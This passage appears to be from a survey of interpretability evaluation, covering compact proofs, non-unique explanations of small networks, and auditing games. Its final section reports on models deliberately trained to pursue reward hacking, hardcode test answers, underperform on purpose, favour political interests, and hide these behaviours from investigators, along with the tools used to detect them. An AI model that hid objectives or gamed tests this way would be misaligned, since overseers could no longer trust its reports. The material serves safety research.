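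### Why the experiments did not decide between them

Both research teams had correctly described something in the weights. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence for the representation account also fitted their coset account, because functions that are constant on cosets tend to concentrate on a few representations. Counting shared cosets also produces scores that correlate with the matrix traces. Stander's team found no sign of the matrix multiplication itself that the representation account proposed, except for the representation that uses only +1 and −1. The representation account also did not predict that neurons would be constant on cosets.

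In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both accounts were incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues had not explained why the network used its particular numbers. Many other numbers would also cancel in the right cases, but some of them would nearly cancel in the wrong cases too and cause mistakes.

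The interventions used to test the coset account could not settle the matter either. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Different results could have refuted the coset account, but a network that worked in another way could also produce results consistent with it.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both sets of observations. Turning or reflecting a tetrahedron can swap its corners without changing its shape. The four-by-four matrices for five-card shuffles likewise rearrange five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. The network learns such a set of points and has neurons for each of the 25 ordered pairs. The neurons' inputs come from the representation's matrices, as in the first account, and are constant on cosets because many shuffles send a given point to the same place.

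For one neuron's response to one input, the new description is mathematically equivalent to the two earlier observations combined. It adds an account of how the neurons work together. It also explains why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The more common one needs only five points, and therefore 25 pairs, while the other needs at least ten points and 100 pairs.

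### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The researcher uses an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy is at least some figure, called a lower bound. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, but takes a long time. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof whose lower bound is still close to the true accuracy.

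In the modular sum, with frequencies 1 and 2 and modulus 7, the formula gives the correct answer a lead of 1.60 for all 49 pairs of inputs. Suppose a researcher can show from the weights that the real network's scores never differ from the formula's by more than 0.5. At worst, the correct answer loses 0.5 and a rival gains 0.5, which leaves a lead of 0.60. Because the formula's lead is the same for every pair, calculating it once and combining it with the error limit proves that the network gets all 49 sums right. If the researcher can only show that the scores are within 0.9, the two errors could total 1.8, which is more than the lead, so the proof fails and the guaranteed accuracy is zero even if the network never makes a mistake.

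A guarantee proved from a false explanation is still true, because the proof has to account for every difference between the explanation and the real weights. The proof assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts with typical values, which may be a less strict test.

Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 one-layer transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation is that the networks pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Running all 16.8 million inputs gave an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent and took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A second proof separated the network into three paths and checked only sequences with at most three different numbers. It guaranteed 95.3 per cent accuracy with about 2²⁵ operations,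 roughly four million times fewer. Proofs that used the explanation more fully took around 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guaranteed only about 70 per cent. For proofs of a given type, the bound tended to be tighter when a network's weights were closer to the simplified version in the explanation.

### What the rival accounts could guarantee

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on five-card shuffles and calculated a lower bound for each. All the networks were perfectly accurate, so a complete explanation should have given a bound near 100 per cent.

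| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not reported |
| Unified account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Unified account, the 55 networks it appeared to fit | 91.7% | Not reported separately |

They also could not get a useful bound from the representation account alone, because it does not explain the multiplication step and so provides little basis for a proof.

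The average was 50.4 per cent because the unified account guaranteed nearly full accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for the rest. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks in the second group lacked some of the required pairs of points or combined them inconsistently. All 100 networks had passed the earlier tests for representations and cosets, so the researchers learned that they did not understand some of the networks only when the proofs failed.

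The coset account's bound of zero could result from a poor translation of the informal explanation into a proof, even if the explanation is good. Wu and colleagues wrote the proof themselves, and they acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They treat a tight bound from a short proof as strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless bound as only weak evidence against one. Even when a bound is tight, a different explanation might support an equally good proof.

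### Why the proofs are hard to scale

All these proofs concern networks with one layer, and the main difficulty in extending them to deeper networks is noise. After a researcher has described the main pattern in each weight matrix, small irregularities remain. In practice many of them cancel, but the researcher cannot assume this in a proof without knowing why they do. If each step in a calculation multiplies a number by a factor that is uncertain by 10 per cent, the result could be 33 per cent too high after three steps and 17 times the correct value after 30.

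Even with only three matrices, Gross and colleagues could approximate the product well, but when they approximated each matrix separately, their limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise fails to build up across layers. If so, a researcher could understand every important part of a large network and still be unable to prove anything useful about it. Researchers could avoid this by estimating the typical case instead of proving guarantees about the worst case, but they might then accept a false explanation.

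The proof also needs an exact statement of what the network should do and on which inputs. Arithmetic provides both, but for a language model, someone would first have to define the set of input texts and a way to score the answers.

There has been some progress in reducing the computation required. Wu and colleagues report that Yip and colleagues treated a modular-addition network's neurons as approximating an integral, which let them bound the network's error with a calculation whose time grows only linearly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging any explanation that describes a network's causal mechanism, on the grounds that they measure both accuracy and simplicity. This argument supports using the method, but the noise problem remains.

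### A common account of modular arithmetic

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one procedure, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 5 and 7 are enough to identify a whole number below 35. For example, only 17 leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to an evenly spaced set, and only one number is in both sets.

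A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be divided into equal groups like this, but a network can approximate the division. In one pizza network, neurons with frequency 15 respond to numbers about 59/15, or 3.93, apart, so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds to the numbers four above and four below it. Groups of neurons with other frequencies respond to other sets. The table for modulus 7 shows the same pattern on a small scale: frequency 1 favours 0, 1 and 2, frequency 2 favours 1, 4 and 5, and 1 is the only number that both favour. The paper finds this pattern in both a clock and a pizza.

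The earlier distinction still holds, because the clock and the pizza are different calculations. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the clock as adding angles and the pizza as adding vectors. Whether the two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail an explanation should include. Chughtai and colleagues had already distinguished strong universality, in which similarly trained networks learn the same circuits, from weak universality, in which they share only general principles. They found that networks learned different representations in different training runs, which supports weak universality, as does the account that covers both clocks and pizzas.

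Modular multiplication had seemed to need a messier algorithm, because networks trained on it appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, attributes this to analysing the networks with Fourier analysis suited to addition. With modulus 7, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then repeat. To multiply 3 by 5, a network can add their exponents, 1 and 5, on a clock with six hours. The result is 0, and 3⁰ is 1, the remainder when 15 is divided by 7. The paper finds that only a few frequencies stand out when the numbers are ordered by their exponents as powers of 3 or a similar base.

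### Methods for finding and methods for checking

Nobody independently knew the correct explanation here, by the test applied to the earlier cases. Researchers knew the right answer to every sum and shuffle, but not how the networks reached it. The existing methods found real patterns, but researchers inferred incompatible algorithms from them. No better reference was available to settle the disagreement, because producing one would have required explaining the networks first.

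In the dispute over shuffles, compact proofs improved the baseline knowledge by giving researchers a reason to trust the unified account for about half the networks and showing that the rest needed more work. Wu and colleagues found the account itself by studying the weights more closely, not from the proofs, and earlier researchers could have done the same. To tell the clock from the pizza, researchers needed only a rival formula and measurements on which the two would differ, not a formal proof.

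This supports the view that methods are scarce, but these researchers already had several ways to produce explanations and mainly lacked a way to check them. People who blame unreliable knowledge have been asking for such checks, so the case supports their view nearly as much. Compact proofs can show how much of a network's accuracy an explanation accounts for, but not how many other explanations would do as well. If the network is small enough, researchers can find out by listing them all.

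## A small logic network with many valid explanations

Researchers can list every candidate explanation of a small enough network and count how many pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether only one would pass. They used networks trained on logic functions such as exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

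### Circuit first or algorithm first

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They searched it in two ways, which correspond to the two main ways researchers study larger networks.

The circuit-first search tests every possible subnetwork by deleting the rest of the network, and keeps those that still compute XOR without error. It then interprets each surviving circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron. An assignment passes if some threshold on the neuron's activation separates the 0s from the 1s as the gate requires, given the gates assigned to the neurons that feed into that neuron. The network contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

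The algorithm-first search starts with a formula for XOR and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. Each placement is tested with interchange interventions and passes only if the network and the formula give the same output after every possible swap, which is an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. Méloux and colleagues tried two formulas on this network and found passing placements for both, 159 in total.

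A more thorough search of a second XOR network found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. Four of the 56 listed formulas passed, with 12 placements in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the counts, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

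### How different the explanations are

Some of these explanations differ only in notation. Two of the four formulas that passed in the second network are

NOT(A AND B) AND (A OR B)

NOT((A AND B) OR NOT(A OR B))

The same neurons hold the intermediate results in both formulas, but the second formula swaps the meanings of 0 and 1 in those neurons. The other two formulas are related in the same way, so only two of the four are distinct. The second pair computes XOR and then unnecessarily checks again that at least one input is 1.

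Other explanations differ only in situations that never arise. One circuit in this network has 24 interpretations. In the first two, the neurons in the first hidden layer are p = NOT(A AND B) and q = NOT(A OR B). The neurons in the second hidden layer are r, which is 0 only when p is 1 and q is 0, and s = p OR q.

| A, B | p | q | r | s | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
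| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first interpretation is that the output is NOT r, and the second is that it is s AND NOT r. These would differ only if r and s were both 0, and no row of the table has that combination. But a researcher could create it by running the network on the input 0, 1 and replacing s with its value for the input 1, 1. The output should stay at 1 under the first interpretation and change to 0 under the second. The circuit-first search doesn't include this test.

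That may partly explain why the algorithm-first search accepts far fewer explanations. In each of their basic networks, Méloux and colleagues found an average of 2.7 valid algorithms with about 10 placements, compared with 52 circuits and 107,000 interpretations from the circuit-first search. The comparison is not quite fair, because the algorithm-first search considered only formulas built from AND, OR and NOT.

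### Two copies of one input

In the second XOR network, either of two neurons can serve as A OR B. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of this kind of redundancy. The network in the example has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two hidden units, A and B, both copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either unit is 1.

Setting either A or B to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who tests one unit at a time could therefore conclude that neither matters. A search for faithful circuits will find three: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates only the third. A and B are interchangeable, so any rule that favours one of them is arbitrary.

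One more test, an interchange intervention, keeps X at 0 but sets A to 1, the value A would have if X were 1. The real network then outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B does not depend on A and predicts 0. Setting B to 1 eliminates the circuit that contains only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both units remains. The completeness test from the indirect-object study would eliminate the same two circuits.

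The parts in the smallest faithful circuit were therefore enough to produce the output, but the circuit was the wrong explanation of how the network works.

### Maps that do the algorithm's work

Interchange interventions also have a weakness, which appears when researchers stop assuming that each variable has its own neurons and consider that it may be spread over a whole layer. To find such a variable, they use an alignment map, an invertible function that recodes the layer's activations as a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers between two inputs, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search trains the map to make these swaps succeed.

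The risk is that the map will do part of the computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two circuits that an invertible recoding turns into each other. Both take two pairs of bits and output true if both pairs match or neither does, and false otherwise. The first circuit computes F (whether the first pair matches) and S (whether the second does), then compares them. The second computes F and the final result R directly from the inputs, and its last step only copies R.

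Suppose a network works like the second circuit, but a researcher believes it works like the first. The researcher can recover S from the network, because S is 1 exactly when F and R are equal. On an input where only the first pair matches, F is 1 and R is 0, so the map gives S = 0. The researcher then replaces F with 0 from another input. In the first circuit, F and S would now be equal, so the output would be 1. The map converts F = 0 and S = 0 back into the network's variables by setting R to 1, which the network copies to the output. The test succeeds every time because the map compares F with S, even though the network never does so and never uses F.

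Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen for any algorithm. If a network meets five conditions, some map aligns it perfectly with every algorithm that solves the same task:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
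4. The network's neurons can be divided up in an order that matches the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Under the second condition, a layer's activations always identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input. The third condition ensures that the map can then output an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem also doesn't cover untrained networks, which fail the fifth condition, so the evidence for those comes from experiments.

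In the first experiment, small networks learned to compare two pairs, with each item in a pair now a list of four numbers. With linear maps, which can only form weighted sums of activations, the algorithms that compute F, or F and S, fitted the earlier layers much better than the third. With non-linear maps, the same algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly, which removed the difference that had seemed to show where the network keeps the two variables. The most complex maps reached more than 80 per cent IIA even on networks with random weights. A third algorithm, which stores a copy of the first item, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were still too simple, which shows that a map can exist but be hard to learn.

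The second experiment used the indirect-object task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The proposed algorithm stores one variable, the order in which the two names appear, and uses it to choose the answer. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with models that had random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent before, at and after that point.

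These scores depended on using the same names to train and test the map. IIA was low when the two sets of names did not overlap. Testing on new names would therefore have exposed the false alignment without a comparison with a random network.

### Restricting the maps

Researchers could respond by allowing only linear maps. A linear map could not have made the comparison in the two-pair example, and in the Pythia experiment linear maps approached a perfect score only once the model had learned the task. But this restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly, and there is evidence that some are stored in other ways. Linear maps may miss those variables, but if any map is allowed, researchers can find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and recommend deciding case by case.

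Linear maps can mislead as well. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a normal language model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine, but that the rest of the model doesn't use. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two, so that swapping "man" for "woman" pushes the verb from "is" towards "are". An interchange test would then wrongly suggest that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs. The patching illusion in the indirect-object section worked similarly, but it relied on a direction that is inactive on normal inputs, whereas the model regularly uses the verb direction here.

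Sutter and colleagues found such false features in pretrained models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing interchange tests is necessary but not sufficient for a proposed variable to be credible.

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before neural networks. An early account held that a physical system runs a program if its states can be matched to the program's states so that the transitions correspond. Critics replied that, with enough freedom in the matching, almost any system would run almost any program. Geiger and colleagues accept that a causal account of computation must still settle which matchings are allowed, and they argue for approaching this through generalization and prediction. The failure on new names supports their argument. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve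 Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that a network and an algorithm can agree under every intervention without that agreement determining where the network represents each variable. Determining this requires a separate condition that assigns each variable its own block of the network.

### Identifiability as a unique best answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a definition that covers both the redundant circuits and the flexible maps. An interpretability task has three parts: a set of questions about the network, with a weight μ for each; a set E of admissible explanations; and a measure D of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. The error of an explanation e is the weighted average

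L(e) = Σ μ(q) × D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest error, apart from differences that everyone has agreed to ignore.

In the network with two copies, suppose X is 1 half the time and the only question is what the network normally outputs. The A-only circuit, the B-only circuit and the circuit with both units all have an error of 0, and the empty circuit has an error of 1/2. Three explanations tie, so the task is not identifiable. Suppose instead that this question gets half the weight, and "what if A is set to 1?" and "what if B is set to 1?" get a quarter each. The A-only circuit gives the wrong answer to the question about B whenever X is 0, so its error is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The B-only circuit also has an error of 1/8. The circuit with both units still has an error of 0, so the task is now identifiable even though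 the network is the same.

The paper distinguishes two causes of ties. In underspecification, many models fit the evidence, which is too limited to choose among them. This mainly affects methods that predict without intervening. For example, if every negative review in a data set is short, a probe that reads sentiment and one that reads length will both be right every time. The remedy is to admit fewer explanations, such as by limiting probe complexity. In overdetermination, several mechanisms in the network can each produce the behaviour on their own, as in the network with two copies. This mainly affects circuit-finding and other causal methods, and the remedy is to ask more questions, usually through more specific interventions. If some admissible explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but cannot increase it.

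Requiring the smallest circuit does not break the tie between the A-only and B-only circuits. More interchange tests of the same kind do not rule out the map that compared F with S, because it passes all of them. The problem in that case is that the set of admissible maps is too large.

### Realism, simplicity and usefulness

People who accept that several explanations pass current tests still disagree about how much this matters. A realist holds that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not anyone can find it. All the results above are compatible with this view, since the tests may be too weak. But a realist, more than anyone else, needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so the lack of identifiability is a serious practical problem for them.

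Another response is to choose between explanations by simplicity and similar criteria, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well. This would remove the superfluous step from the second pair of XOR formulas. The approach fails when the candidates are symmetrical. Méloux and colleagues also found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is enough reason to reject an entirely different account of a network.

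Pragmatists respond that an explanation only needs to help people predict or control the network, so several can be good at once. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. But explanations that are equally useful for one purpose may not be for another. In the network with two copies, the A-only circuit is enough to predict Y, but disabling A will not switch the behaviour off, because B takes over. That failure would matter a great deal if the behaviour were dangerous. A pragmatist therefore has to name the purpose before testing the explanation.

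### A proposal to disclose assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors to publish the assumptions their causal claims depend on, as economists are expected to. They argue that a good score on a test such as faithfulness does not show that the proposed mechanism is the cause of the behaviour. That conclusion needs further assumptions, such as that patching did not activate a parallel pathway.

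Their proposal has five requirements. Authors should:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to establish it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the results would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what happens to the conclusions if the key assumptions fail.

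To show the need for this, they audited ten prominent papers, including the original study of the indirect-object circuit. None had a section on these assumptions, six discussed them partially, and four did not state them. Five papers treated a test score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept the score and the claim separate. One person classified all the papers, which were not a random sample.

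In a second audit, two coders classified 30 papers. Again, they recorded no section dedicated to assumptions, and they judged that between 19 and 26 papers used a test score in place of the missing assumptions, depending on how disagreements were resolved. Agreement between the coders was weak, at 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for the substitution, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More seriously, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract rarely reveals whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so the finding of 0 out of 30 adds little to the smaller audit. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they did not code full texts but still treat this finding as their most robust result.

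The proposal is sensible even if the audits are weak evidence of how common the problem is. For the indirect-object circuit, one listed assumption would be that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, which the original paper's completeness test had called into question. Disclosing assumptions would not make the circuit unique, though, and Lin and Liu recognise that the disclosure sections could become boilerplate.

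### What an answer key should contain

Méloux and colleagues used exhaustive search to obtain unusually complete reference knowledge of their smallest networks, in the form of a list of explanations. A benchmark that used only one of these as its answer key would penalise methods for finding the others. In the network with two copies, a key containing only A would mark B as an error, even in the circuit that survives every intervention. If no single explanation is true at the chosen level of description, the key should contain every explanation that passes the stated tests, and two methods that return different ones do not contradict each other.

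This weakens both diagnoses in their simplest forms, since neither better methods nor better baseline knowledge can recover a unique explanation that does not exist. But researchers need both to find out whether a unique explanation exists. They need better methods because ruling out redundant circuits takes new interventions, and better baseline knowledge because ruling out flexible maps takes a justified belief about how networks store information.

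Even when a network has many valid explanations, they can have some findings in common. All 12 valid placements in the second XOR network assign A AND B, or its negation, to the same neuron. They differ in which neuron holds A OR B and in whether they include a superfluous step, but a researcher could report the role of the neuron that computes A AND B or its negation without choosing among them.

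## Language models with planted behaviours

Méloux and colleagues listed every valid explanation of their XOR networks, but nobody can do that for a language model. Researchers can instead plant a behaviour in the model, such as flattering every user, and test whether investigators who do not know about it can discover it. The researchers then know the behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it, whereas in InterpBench the mechanism is known too.

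### Auditing games

Researchers call this test an auditing game. The organisers train a behaviour into a model, give the model to investigators without naming the behaviour, and compare how often the investigators find it with different tools. If investigators succeed in 40 per cent of attempts with ordinary prompting and in 55 per cent when they can also use a sparse autoencoder, the autoencoder has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. This measures whether a tool is useful but not whether its output is accurate, because a badly labelled latent could still lead someone to ask the right question.

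Casper and colleagues ran an early version of this kind of test in 2023 with trojans, which are planted triggers that make a network misbehave. A trigger can be an arbitrary pattern that appears in no existing data set, so nobody can find it by studying the network's ordinary mistakes. The researchers used nine tools to generate images meant to resemble the triggers of 12 trojans, then asked people to use the images to pick each trigger from a multiple-choice list. Even with the better tools, people chose correctly less than half the time on average. Combining all nine tools worked best.

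In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether teams of human investigators could find a language model's hidden objective. They had trained the model, partly on invented documents, to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training without doing what the designers wanted. They had also trained it not to reveal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report that three of the four teams found it.

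That result shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, but four attempts on one model are too few to rank the tools they used. The same people also cannot repeat the audit, because they already know the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit any number of times, but kept the same model. Success also depends on the planted behaviour. Taylor and colleagues found that investigators who could only prompt the models could not identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

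### Fifty-six models with known secrets

AuditBench provides 56 versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B for agents to audit. Each plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise and everyone else ordinary feedback, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

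Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. For transcript training, they used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displays the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. For document training, they generated 40,000 invented reports of evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed to the behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers trained the models to hide it. They collected confessions, had another model rewrite them without the admission, and trained on the rewritten answers. For half of the models they used KTO, which also treats the original confessions as examples to avoid, and this reduced confessions further. They trained one model for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession, for a total of 56.

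The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can always chat with the model under audit and usually has one other tool. After a fixed amount of work, it makes ten guesses, and a language model counts the audit as a success if any guess matches the planted behaviour. Each tool's score is based on 896 audits, 16 of each model.

Black-box tools work only with text. In text completion, the agent gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual conversation format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's answer. Each tool also has a scaffolded version, in which another language model generates many prompts and returns all the results at once.

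White-box tools read or alter activations. Besides SAEs, they include steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into predicted words. They also include activation oracles, language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
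|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped only on the easiest models, which had document training and the milder training against confession. On these models, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with KTO training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Activation oracles were among the best of the five, while SAEs and the logit lens made little difference on any type of model.

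Even the modest gain may be somewhat inflated, because Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 models that appear to be included in the published results. All 12 had the milder training against confessing.

The way a model acquired its behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which combined transcript training with KTO. On the hardest type, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with none, and the best tool added only 2.1 percentage points. A benchmark made entirely of document-trained models would have made several tools look much better.

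### Evidence that the agent did not use

These failures count against the methods by the test used for the microprocessor, because Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they had planted and the agent usually missed it. But in many audits the tool had returned useful evidence. For example, one model writes code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding their answers. The SAE returned latents about the format of competitive programming problems for that model, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tried a task that would have exposed the cheating.

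Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. When it had Petri's transcripts, it spent much of its effort on suspicions taken from them and missed behaviours it would otherwise have found by chatting with the model. A more capable agent might use the same tools better, which could change their ranking.

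There were also some clear successes. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discusses specific laws. In the version with document training and milder training against confession, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's latents for AI governance helped the agent decide what to ask about. However, the agent succeeded in 14 audits with activation oracles and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling, which needs no access to activations.

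### Checking that the behaviour is there

An audit score means little if the model does not behave as the organisers intended. Sheshadri and colleagues checked this by giving each model 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour. Every model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did, but a model could pass this check with a very weak version of the behaviour.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, set a stricter standard. They screened 13 of the smaller models that accompany AuditBench, which are versions of Qwen3-14B with transcript training and KTO, against two preregistered criteria. A model had to show the behaviour on more than 50 per cent of the prompts meant to trigger it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between its rate and the original Qwen's also had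 to lie entirely above 20 percentage points.

Seven of the 13 models met both criteria. The six that failed had these behaviours:

- flattering the user
- promoting itself
- deferring to users who are wrong
- favouring Russian interests
- writing reward functions that a model could exploit
- hiding messages about AI welfare in synthetic data

A model can fail this screening and still have the planted behaviour. Suppose that, with 50 prompts per model, the planted model shows the behaviour 60 per cent of the time and the original 30 per cent. The gap is 30 points, but its confidence interval runs from about 11 to 49, so the model fails despite showing the behaviour twice as often. A model that went from 2 to 45 per cent would fail too, because its rate is below 50 per cent. Flattery and deference may also be common in the original Qwen, which would leave little room for a gap, and the trigger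 prompts might be poor.

The failures also do not directly apply to AuditBench's main results, which come from the Llama models. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent reliably identified two of the failed behaviours, flattery and self-promotion, in Llama just by chatting with it. The screening does show that a behaviour on AuditBench's list may be weak or hard to distinguish in a particular model. An investigator who correctly reported nothing unusual about such a model would lose marks.

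An agent may also get no credit for reporting a real problem that nobody planted, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the flaws Llama already had. The incomplete answer key for the indirect-object circuit created the same difficulty.

Kane and colleagues wanted clear cases for testing a new method, which trains a small random fraction of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some context tends to adopt it generally after this limited training, while one without it needs more. The method distinguished all seven screened models from the original Qwen, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviour. It also worked on a behaviour that had not been planted. A large search had already found prompts that make another Qwen model claim to have run code when it has not, and training 5 per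 cent of the adjustable weights brought out 64 per cent as much of that behaviour as training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found.

An auditor has to suspect a behaviour before using this method, and Kane and colleagues do not know how often it gives false alarms. They also did not test it on the six models that failed the screening. Those include the one with the subtle political loyalty, which is closer to what auditors worry about than an assistant that defends the dignity of inanimate objects. Keeping only the clear cases makes the answers more reliable but the test less like a real audit.

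### Traces left by narrow training

Planting can also make a behaviour too easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, some had learned to give risky financial or medical advice, and one had come to favour cats after training on lists of numbers. The researchers ran each model on 10,000 unrelated passages from the web, did the same with the version from before this training, and subtracted the activations:

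δ = h(after) − h(before)

They then averaged δ over all the passages for each of the first five tokens. Averaging removes whatever varies from passage to passage and keeps any constant shift. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. On one passage it changes from (1, 4) to (3, 4.5), and on another from (−2, 0) to (0, −0.5). The differences are (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), which average to (2, 0). Training has therefore raised the first number by 2 on texts unrelated to the training data.

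The shift was surprisingly easy to interpret. Minder and colleagues inserted it into a short prompt and looked at the model's 20 most probable next words. Depending on the model, between 20 and 80 per cent of these words were related to the training data. For the model that favoured cats, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the shift to that model's activations while it wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced a joke about coffee for cat lovers.

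An agent with this information and five exchanges with each model identified the general purpose of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could only chat identified it for 39 per cent, even with 50 exchanges.

Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. Every training example has the same theme, so a model can reduce its error by representing that theme all the time. When they removed the shift from three models, all three became worse at predicting their training data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind.

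Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the shift. One ordinary passage for every ten training documents made a clear difference, and with equal amounts of each, the agents no longer did well. But in a small Llama model, the mixture also weakened the false belief the researchers were trying to plant.

This may explain part of the pattern in AuditBench. Half of the transcript-training data consisted of ordinary conversations, while the document-training data apparently included none. Document-trained models might therefore be easier to audit because their data was more uniform, rather than because documents hide a behaviour less well. AuditBench also did not test comparing a model with an earlier version of itself, so its ranking omits a white-box method that does very well on planted behaviours.

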